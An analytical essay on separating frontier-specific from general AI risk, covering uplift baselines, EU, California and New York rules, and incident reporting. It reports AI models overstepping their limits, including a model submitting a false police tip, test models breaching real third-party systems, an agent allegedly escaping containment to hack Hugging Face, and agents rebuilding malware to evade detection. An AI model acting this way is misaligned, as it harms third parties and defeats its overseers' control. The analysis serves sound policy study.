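# Separating Frontier-Specific Risk from General AI Risk When Attributing Harms

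## What it means for a harm to depend on frontier capabilities

Attributing a harm to frontier AI means judging whether the harm depended on the most capable AI models of the day, or whether older, cheaper or freely downloadable models would have done as well. The question comes up before a model's release, when testers ask what damage it could do, and again after a harm has occurred. It is narrower than the question of whether AI caused the harm. For example, a model may write the email used in a successful fraud even though a model two years older would have written one just as good.

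A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. The definition includes a date because this year's frontier model will probably be an ordinary tool before long. A *widely available capability* is something that the actors in question could already do, at the date of the harm, with tools or models they had access to. This depends on the actors, since an intelligence service has access to more of these than a teenager with a laptop.

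Bicycle theft shows how the remaining terms fit together. Suppose a thief cuts through a good lock with a cordless grinder that came on the market last month. Deciding whether the theft depended on the new grinder takes a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. Here the difference is that the thief doesn't have the new grinder, but someone still has to specify what the thief would have used instead. That choice fixes the *baseline*, the situation without the new tool. *Uplift* is the measured gain over the baseline. Suppose that in 100 attempts with each tool on this kind of lock, thieves succeed 10 times with a hacksaw, 40 times with the grinder that every hardware shop already sells, and 50 times with the new one. Compared with the hacksaw, the new grinder brings 40 more successes, for five times as many in total. Compared with the ordinary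 grinder, it brings 10 more, an increase of a quarter. Both figures are correct, but thieves would have had 30 of those 40 extra successes with the ordinary grinder.

For AI, the hacksaw corresponds to a *pre-AI baseline* of search engines, books, experts and ordinary software, with no modern AI models. The shop grinder corresponds to a *post-AI baseline*, which includes the models already released. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to whichever baseline has been stated. *Frontier uplift* is the part of the uplift that remains when the comparison group has a widely available model. A *frontier-specific harm* is one that would not have happened, or would have been clearly smaller or less likely, if only widely available capabilities had existed.

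Much of the published work compares AI with conventional tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as what a frontier model adds beyond those tools, and proposes measuring it as the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. If a new model scores 5 on that ratio and an older model scores 4 against the same baseline, people perform only 25% better with the new model than with the older one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to centre their reasoning on marginal risk, and uses the search engine as its example of the earlier technology. These are sensible ways to find out what AI adds, but they don't show how much of that depends on frontier capabilities.

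### Four claims that are easy to run together

When people call something "a frontier AI harm", they may mean any of four things:

1. The harm involved AI.
2. The harm needed some AI. With no modern model at all, it would not have happened, or would have been clearly smaller or less likely.
3. The harm needed a frontier model. Widely available models would not have been enough.
4. The harm needed this particular model. Even a rival at the same level would not have done.

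Each claim asks for more than the one before it, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

Public statistics count harms in which an AI system was involved. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. An event qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The researchers coded each incident by the kind of harm, who suffered it, where it arose, and which organisation provided or deployed the system. None of these labels records how the system compared with others available at the time, so separating frontier cases from ordinary ones requires going back to each incident.

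Growth in such counts has the same limit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives about 2,700 records of incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The figures come from a monitor of news reports run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The paper presents the rise alongside improving frontier capabilities and widening adoption. Wider adoption alone could produce the rise, and so could more journalists covering the subject.

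Evidence that a harm needed some AI is harder to find, and the better examples come from developers who can see how attackers used their models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and European targets by an actor whom Anthropic connects to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. In the past, a new detection slowed attackers down because they had to go back and rework their malware. It is hard to see how the group could have repeated this process so quickly without a modern model, so the case that the harm needed some AI looks fairly good.

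The evidence from Anthropic's cyber cases supports a need for some AI but doesn't settle whether the attackers needed a frontier model. They used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its highest classes, Fable and Mythos, and the only misuse of them in the report was one case of illicit distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its outputs. However, an Opus model may have been near the frontier at the time of a given attack. The absence of cyber misuse on the highest classes could also be due more to their safeguards, which Anthropic describes as greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber tasks, than to a lack of interest among criminals. Anthropic also picked these cases for being notable and new, so they don't show how often misuse takes this form.

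Logs show which model an attacker used, but not whether only that model would do. This last claim is still the one they most easily seem to support, because they identify the model. In one group of thefts that Anthropic attributes to affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, an operator spent about three weeks attacking further organisations through an AI access key stolen from a victim. The operator may have used that model as much because the stolen key gave access to it as because it could do anything better than its rivals.

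### Capability, propensity, reach and safeguards

A frontier model can contribute to a harm for reasons that have little to do with its frontier capabilities. It helps to separate what the model can do from what it tends to do, how many people or systems it affects, and whether the safeguards around it worked.

*Capability* is what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include major AI developers, gives a typical example in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), in which a model lets low-skilled people build chemical weapons that previously only well-resourced states could make. If that happened, and no older model could have given the same help, the harm would be frontier-specific in the plainest sense.

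*Propensity is* what a model tends to do, given that it can. In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, one of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues describe. Very simple programs can print that sentence, and the failure was that Gemini produced it when nothing in the task called for it. Propensity is measured as a rate under stated conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives two conditions that should be reported with that rate. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that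 accompany general releases.

*Reach* is the number of people or systems a model affects. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. If a search engine with few users had made the same changes, hardly anyone would have noticed. More generally, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* associates systemic risks with widespread deployment and "not exclusively model-level capabilities".

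A *safeguard failure* is a breakdown in the filters, access controls or isolation meant to prevent a model from causing or enabling harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, this route gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. Such failures can come from a simple configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test environment was actually connected to the open internet, and Claude got into real third-party systems.

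Only capability is frontier-specific by nature, because the frontier is a level of capability. A small model can be abusive, a mediocre one can serve a billion people, and a developer can leave the filters off any model. The other three factors are still relevant to frontier risk. How much a missing safeguard matters depends on what the model can do. Two weeks of unfiltered access to Mythos Preview is worrying because of what the model might be able to contribute to biological misuse, while the same lapse with a model that could offer no more than a textbook would mostly show carelessness. The factors also combine. After its summer incidents, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had made use of various misconfigurations in the isolated test environments, though none led to a compromise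 of outside systems. An investigator has to ask separately how people left these gaps and how the models used them, and then ask whether using them took any unusual skill.

### The Philadelphia false tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which described the case. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, before claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), which carries an ABC News report, quotes Anthropic's description of the model's instructions. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything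 destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip did little damage. It never reached homicide investigators, and police later found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, a delay the department called "unacceptable". Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). *Investigating unintended model actions* lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action and describes the cases as having "minimal real-world impact".

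This incident is a poor example of frontier risk, even though a leading developer's model plainly acted wrongly and a headline could fairly call it an AI incident at a frontier company. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) places the model in the company's "small, fast model class", and the model was nine months old by July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) lists Mythos 5 among Anthropic's most powerful models at that point. More importantly, much older models could type a plausible paragraph into a web form and submit it, and spammers do this without any model. By contrast, it is an open question how much skill was required for the intrusion that same summer into the AI company Hugging Face, allegedly by an OpenAI agent during a cybersecurity test.

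The tip involved AI. This particular tip also needed some AI, since nobody at Anthropic was planning to send the police a false lead by hand. It did not need a frontier model. It may or may not have needed Haiku 4.5, because another small model, given the same page and instructions, might have left the form alone, and only a rerun could settle that. So a harm can depend on one particular model without depending on the frontier. The four claims are nested when "needed" refers to what a model can do, but the nesting can fail when the harm came from what the model tended to do.

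### Who needs the answer, and what a mistake costs

Evaluators need to judge whether a harm depends on frontier capabilities before release, because the answer affects whether a model is released and with what protections. The Frontier Model Forum describes most developers' safety frameworks as setting one threshold of dangerous capability that triggers extra safeguards and a further threshold for deciding whether the safeguarded model is acceptable to deploy. The forum considers these frameworks most useful where a model increases risk rather than just offering a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's version of this condition, which is that a harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could currently cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. The example given of existing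 tools is "those available as of 2021". By that standard, a harm that any downloadable model of 2025 could enable would still count as net new, so the test as illustrated is closer to a test of whether the harm required some AI than of whether it required frontier AI.

Knowing whether a harm depended on frontier capabilities helps incident investigators identify the remedy. In Philadelphia the obvious fixes were an instruction about forms, faster detection, and a change in the model's behaviour. Anthropic chose at least the last, and said it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Holding back a more powerful model would not have helped the police. Regulators need to know whether a harm depended on frontier capabilities to decide which developers and models a rule should cover, though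 statutes have their own definitions. Courts need to know it to decide liability, where formal tests of causation apply.

One error is to blame frontier models for a harm that weaker models can also cause. Suppose a city responded to the false tip by barring frontier models from its websites. The ban would not cover Haiku 4.5 or any of the free models that can fill in a form, but the city would believe it had dealt with the problem. Errors like this also burden legitimate users of the strongest models while leaving the actual cause in place.

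The opposite mistake is to overlook a new danger because it appears alongside familiar ones. The espionage campaign that rebuilt its own malware also relied on phishing and stolen passwords, both decades-old techniques. An investigator who classified the whole campaign as phishing would have been right about most of it but would have missed the malware rebuilding, the one part that changed the defenders' position.

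Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety studies, overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. At that minimum, the two errors are equally likely, but the standard is still far stricter about misses than the 80 per cent detection rate common in behavioural research. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, it seems right to accept even more false alarms in order to miss less. The argument for doing so is much weaker for a spam-filtered web form, or for a court deciding whether one company should pay for a harm that a dozen others' models could equally have produced.

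## What laws and reporting rules require to be shown

An investigator has to choose which comparison to make before measuring anything, and where a statute applies, its wording often determines that choice. The main texts are the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All of them target the most advanced models, but only the European definition depends on comparing those models with weaker ones.

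The EU also has a Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to comply with the Act. In the table, "the Code" means the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security.

| Rule | What someone has to show | Comparison it implies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | The risk is specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models | Frontier models against weaker models |
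| The Code: exemption from security measures | A freely downloadable model is more capable than this one | This model against the best open-weight model |
| The Code: serious incident report | The model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or there is good reason to suspect so | None with other models |
| California and New York: catastrophic risk | A frontier model would materially contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage | None with other models |
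| California and New York: public-information exclusion | The public can get much the same information from something other than a foundation model | This model's output against books, websites and similar sources |
| California and New York: critical safety incident | In most cases, that death, injury or catastrophic harm has occurred | None with other models |

### The European definition of systemic risk

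The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that others build on it. Of the definitions in the table, this one is closest to a frontier-specific harm, though it concerns a risk and not a harm that has already happened.

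Regulators need a quicker way to sort models, so the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That threshold stays fixed as frontier models advance. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code raised this problem in a statement accompanying its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would carry these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

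A company that has signed the Code lists the risks its model might pose and checks each against the essential characteristics of a systemic risk, the first of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The company must also assess four risks in every case, without first having to prove a link to the frontier: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

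It is less clear whether a risk still meets the definition once the capability behind it becomes common. Suppose that in 2025 only three models can guide an amateur through a difficult stage of making a pathogen, and that by 2027 anyone can download a model that can.

The argument that the risk no longer meets the Act's definition rests on the wording. If hundreds of models can do something, the resulting risk is hardly "specific to" the most advanced ones. The chairs read the Act this way and asked the European Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. A practical argument is that strict duties on a company whose model adds nothing to what people can already download would cost money without making anyone safer. The same reasoning appears in the Code's treatment of theft, which exempts a model from the security commitment if at least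 one openly downloadable model has superior capabilities, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

On the other side, a frontier model in 2027 would still have the capability, probably in a stronger form, and the amateur might then get through the next two stages as well. It would also be odd for the law to stop covering a danger just when the most people could cause it, and a developer could bring about that result by releasing a dangerous model openly. The Code offers some support for this side. Its recitals call for a purposive reading and invoke the precautionary principle, and its list of named risks doesn't shrink as capabilities spread.

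The wording favours the chairs, but much depends on how finely someone describes the capability.

Whether a risk is specific to frontier models depends on how narrowly the ability behind it is described. A thousand models may be able to help with biology, while the ability to rescue a failed experiment at a particular stage may still be limited to two. An investigator should therefore record the specific ability at issue, with a date, before deciding whether it was common.

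The Code also has a stricter comparison between models, which lets a company skip some duties, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin, and the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. So a company cannot use this comparison to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous free one, although the security exemption allows nearly the same argument.

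According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### California's thresholds and its exclusion for public information

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model solely by the amount of computation used to train it, including later fine-tuning. The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A model above the threshold remains a frontier model under the law even after newer models far surpass it.

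The central term is "catastrophic risk". According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes from a single incident. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In addition, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

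- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law requires both a certain scale of harm and a certain type of conduct. Summaries such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* can obscure this by listing the scale and conduct criteria as four alternatives. On that reading, any cyberattack by an unsupervised model would qualify, however small.

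The statute doesn't define "materially contribute". The ordinary meaning is a contribution that is more than trivial, and nothing in the text makes it depend on whether another model would have contributed as much. Suppose an unsupervised frontier model carries out a cyberattack that does $1.2 billion of damage, and investigators estimate that the attackers would have done $0.1 billion of damage with no AI and $0.9 billion with an open-weight model. The total is over the California threshold, and the frontier model's contribution was surely material because it carried out the attack. But it added only $0.3 billion to the damage the open-weight model would have done, so citing the threshold as proof of $1.2 billion in frontier-specific harm would overstate that harm fourfold.

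The statute then excludes some risks from the definition. One exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Another covers information in a frontier model's output, if that information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

Those last words fix the baseline. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, with no minimum size. A chatbot from 2023 fits that description, and so does a small model that runs on a laptop. Here is how the exclusion works for the same piece of dangerous information, depending on where else people can find it:

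| Where else the information is available | Does the exclusion apply? | Does the information depend on the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| A library book or public website | Yes | No |
| Only older or open-weight foundation models | No | No |
| Nowhere else | No | Yes |

In the middle row, the California exclusion and the frontier question lead to different results, because the exclusion separates AI from other sources but does not separate frontier AI from older AI. A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion by showing that a free model gives the same answer, even if millions of people have downloaded that model.

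There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. If developers could compare each model only with the previous one, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large danger without any one of them counting. But the exclusion doesn't help an investigator decide whether the newest model made the difference.

Two of its terms will also be hard to apply. The first is "substantially similar form". A model can collect facts from forty scattered papers into one clear answer, and those facts were public but arguably not in that form. The second is "information". The exclusion covers only information, so it would not obviously cover a model that finds the mistake in someone's work or carries out a task itself. It is also unclear whether a website that publishes AI-written text counts as the source. If it does, the exclusion will cover more as more such text appears online.

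Legislators added the exclusion late in the bill's passage. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, lists it among the changes they made to address opponents' concerns.

### New York's version

New York adopted almost the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027.

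The bill that New York's legislature first passed had a more demanding causal test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, it required the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in the harm and the harm to be a "probable consequence" of them. The amendment replaced those phrases, though articles from 2025 still quote them. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) uses California's "materially contribute", the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the same exclusion for public information. New York's test therefore also compares a model's information with sources other than foundation models, and leaves open whether the risk is specific to frontier models.

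A clause in the amending act, published by the New York State Senate, leaves a large developer free to assert that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. The clause does not establish how strong that defence is, and questions of civil liability depend on other law.

### The Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a US Army soldier, died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said the driver had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI said ChatGPT had responded with information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

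SB 53 did not exist at the time, but the case is a good test of its exclusion. If OpenAI's description is right, the exclusion would cover the answers. To check this, an investigator would look for the information in each answer the driver relied on in books and websites from before that date, and compare the form in which it appeared. The comparison is easy when an answer repeats a public web page, but harder when it combines several sources to fit the driver's own plan. OpenAI addressed whether the information was public, but said little about how much time or effort ChatGPT saved.

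Suppose the search turned up an answer that appeared on no website and in no book, but that every free chatbot of 2023 would have given. The exclusion would not cover it, because the only other sources were foundation models, but it would still be wrong to call the answer frontier-specific. The exclusion is more informative when it applies, because if an ordinary website had the same information in the same form, the driver didn't need a frontier model to get it.

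The explosion also falls far below the statute's harm thresholds, since it killed one person, seriously injured no one else, and caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage. It involved none of the three kinds of conduct either, because the device was not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and a human carried out the attack. California's definition would therefore leave this event out even if ChatGPT had supplied information that nobody could find elsewhere, so the public availability of the information isn't needed to explain why the law doesn't cover the case.

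A similar event in Europe might be treated differently. The Code has no exclusion for public information and no minimum of 50 casualties. If a signatory had good reason to suspect that its model's answers had indirectly led to one death, it would have to report it to the authorities. It could still argue that the answers hadn't led to the death because anyone could have found the same information with a search engine.

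### What triggers an incident report

In the EU, Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's reporting deadlines apply if the involvement of a company's model "directly or indirectly" led to the harm, or if the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. From the day it learns of the model's involvement, the company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the remaining harms.

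The bar for reporting is deliberately low. The first report covers the chain of events and the model's part in it. A root cause analysis can follow up to 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. The company never has to say whether a weaker model would have done the same. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It would also be a mistake to treat one as a finding that the model's frontier capabilities made a difference.

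California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute does not define the baseline for this increase, which could be the same model before the deception came to light, the developer's previous model, or a world without the model.

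New York covers the same four kinds of incident but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. This gives developers less incentive to delay deciding whether an incident has occurred.

The state said that the Hugging Face intrusion, a hack by OpenAI agents that had broken out of containment, did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's text suggests this is because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage counts only above $1 billion. Under the Code, by contrast, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report within five days, even if no one is injured.

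*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that waiting for confirmed harm misses the gravest cases. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, or discover that a thief has copied the model's weights, but any deaths would happen later, where the developer can't see them. By the time anyone connects those deaths to the model, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The paper proposes immediate escalation for weapons assistance, stolen weights and loss of developer control, whether or not harm has followed. It cites as precedent the World Health Organization's list of diseases, including smallpox, for which a country must report even a single case.

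The criticism fits California well. Gomez and colleagues understate it, because they quote the clause on stolen weights as covering property damage, while the enacted clause covers only death or bodily injury. The criticism fits the EU less well. Article 3(49) depends almost entirely on harm, but the Code counts the theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach whether or not harm follows. The Code also treats a near miss as a possible reason for a company to update the risk report it files with the EU's AI Office. It is uncertain how far these provisions answer the criticism, because the Code is voluntary and the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict.

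Early reporting would leave officials to find the serious events among many that come to nothing. It also doesn't guarantee a better result. When Gomez and colleagues tried their own criteria on ten incidents, the criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Still, a short list of events that developers must always report would clearly help attribution, because nobody would have to work out the counterfactual before reporting and investigators could start while the logs are fresh.

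They also found that the rules handle gradual harm badly. California's thresholds apply to a "single incident", so thousands of small harms from the same cause can't be combined to meet them. In such cases, there may be no way to say whether the harm in any one conversation would have occurred without the AI, even if the effect across a million users is measurable.

Late changes to California's SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. New York made a similar change when it amended the RAISE Act. The earlier text listed the escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls among the events to report, according to the National Law Review's summary, and the amendment replaced that list with California's.

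Pressure to widen California's rules has grown since the summer. OpenAI itself called for the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations by 16 November on matters including expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. In New York, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

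By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model to match the actual frontier, though only the legislature can change it. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outside investigators who want to know whether a weaker model would have done the same harm will usually have to get their evidence elsewhere.

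## Choosing the baseline

Statutes only sometimes fix the comparison, so evaluators and investigators mostly have to choose it themselves. The choice can matter more than anything that happens in the test. Suppose 100 novices attempt a difficult stage of a harmful laboratory task with the help of a new model, and 40 succeed. The testers also know how many people succeeded in groups of the same size that had other kinds of help. (The numbers are invented.)

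| What the comparison group had | Successes out of 100 | Extra successes with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only textbooks and ordinary software | 5 | 35 |
| Web search and an expert to consult | 15 | 25 |
| The best model of 2023 | 20 | 20 |
| The best open-weight model today | 32 | 8 |
| A competitor's current model | 39 | 1 |

The developer can truthfully announce that its model adds one success in a hundred, and a critic can truthfully announce that it adds thirty-five.

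### Which comparison suits which question

Comparing the model with no AI shows the total effect of AI. A health ministry preparing for more attackers needs that figure, because its preparations don't depend on which model helped them. But it would be wrong to attribute all 35 extra successes to the newest model, since 27 of them would have happened with a model that anyone can download. A comparison with no AI is also getting harder to arrange, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links.

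A "no AI" baseline needs to specify what people have instead. It's fair to assume that almost anyone has web search, but not that they have an expert's help. A model as good as a virologist may add nothing for a group that already has one, but the danger may come from people who could never recruit one, and the model adds a great deal for them. So experts belong in the baseline only if the actors in question could realistically get their help. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023", so this baseline includes some AI as well as the experts.

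Comparisons with people are also easy to do badly. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that human baselines need more rigour and transparency before such comparisons can be meaningful, and supplies a reporting checklist. When a bank or hospital replaces an existing process with AI, the natural baseline is the old process, including its mistakes, because the AI did not add an error that the old process made just as often. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make that comparison when nobody knows the right answers, for example because outcomes arrive late or never.

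An older model is the right comparison for finding out what a new release changed, but it can mislead in two ways. If the older model was already dangerous, a small increase in risk doesn't mean the new one is safe. The older model may also no longer be available, since nobody outside a company can use a closed model that the company has retired, so people may not have had access to its capabilities when the new model was released.

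As a baseline, the best open-weight model comes closest to isolating the risk specific to frontier models, because anyone can download it and no company can withdraw it. But the largest open models need expensive hardware, and a petty criminal who uses a chatbot on a phone may not know how to set one up. In that case, the baseline should be the best model the criminal could have used, even if it is weaker.

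Comparing a new model with a competitor's current model shows whether keeping the new one off the market would have changed anything. But a harm can require a frontier model without requiring this particular one. In the table, the new model adds only one success to what its competitor offers, but eight of the 40 successes depend on having one frontier model or the other. If the two companies released their models in the same week, each could use the other's model as its baseline and report a marginal risk of almost nothing.

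### From the debate on open models to company policy

The concept of marginal risk predates AI policy. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that the nuclear and transport industries already use it. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because GAMAB compares new systems with good existing practice, it pushes standards up.

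In AI, the idea of measuring added risk gained ground in the dispute over whether developers should publish their models' weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics of open models need to show how much these models add to what people can do with closed models or older technology such as web search, not just that they can help with a harmful task. They proposed examining the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily society could defend against it, and the assumptions behind the analysis. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to say how large the added risk was. That finding did not favour either side much, since limited research is not evidence that the risk is small.

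Developers then began using marginal risk to decide on their own releases, and some used each other's models as the baseline. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Several have since changed their wording. The table compares the 2025 versions with the latest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

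| Company | Wording in October 2025 | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No such clause, but the company may justify a decision partly by marginal risk, with extra approval if this plays a major role |
| OpenAI | In a similar case, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards", under conditions | Same document |
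| Google DeepMind | Security may be lower if public models of similar capability have weaker security | If similar models have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" |
| Meta | A model is critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | A model counts if it would "substantially contribute" to the scenario |
| Microsoft | Uplift over current tools, "including currently available open-weights models" | Same wording on uplift |

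OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a system, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. The new document has no competitor clause, but OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach.

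OpenAI also uses two different baselines in the same framework. To decide whether a model has dangerous biological capability, it compares the model's help to novices against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. To judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A competitor's release can therefore affect how well OpenAI protects its model, but not whether it counts the model as dangerous. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a similar split. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve policies by an AI evaluation organisation, quotes DeepMind's threshold for weapons uplift as measured against a "baseline without generative AI".

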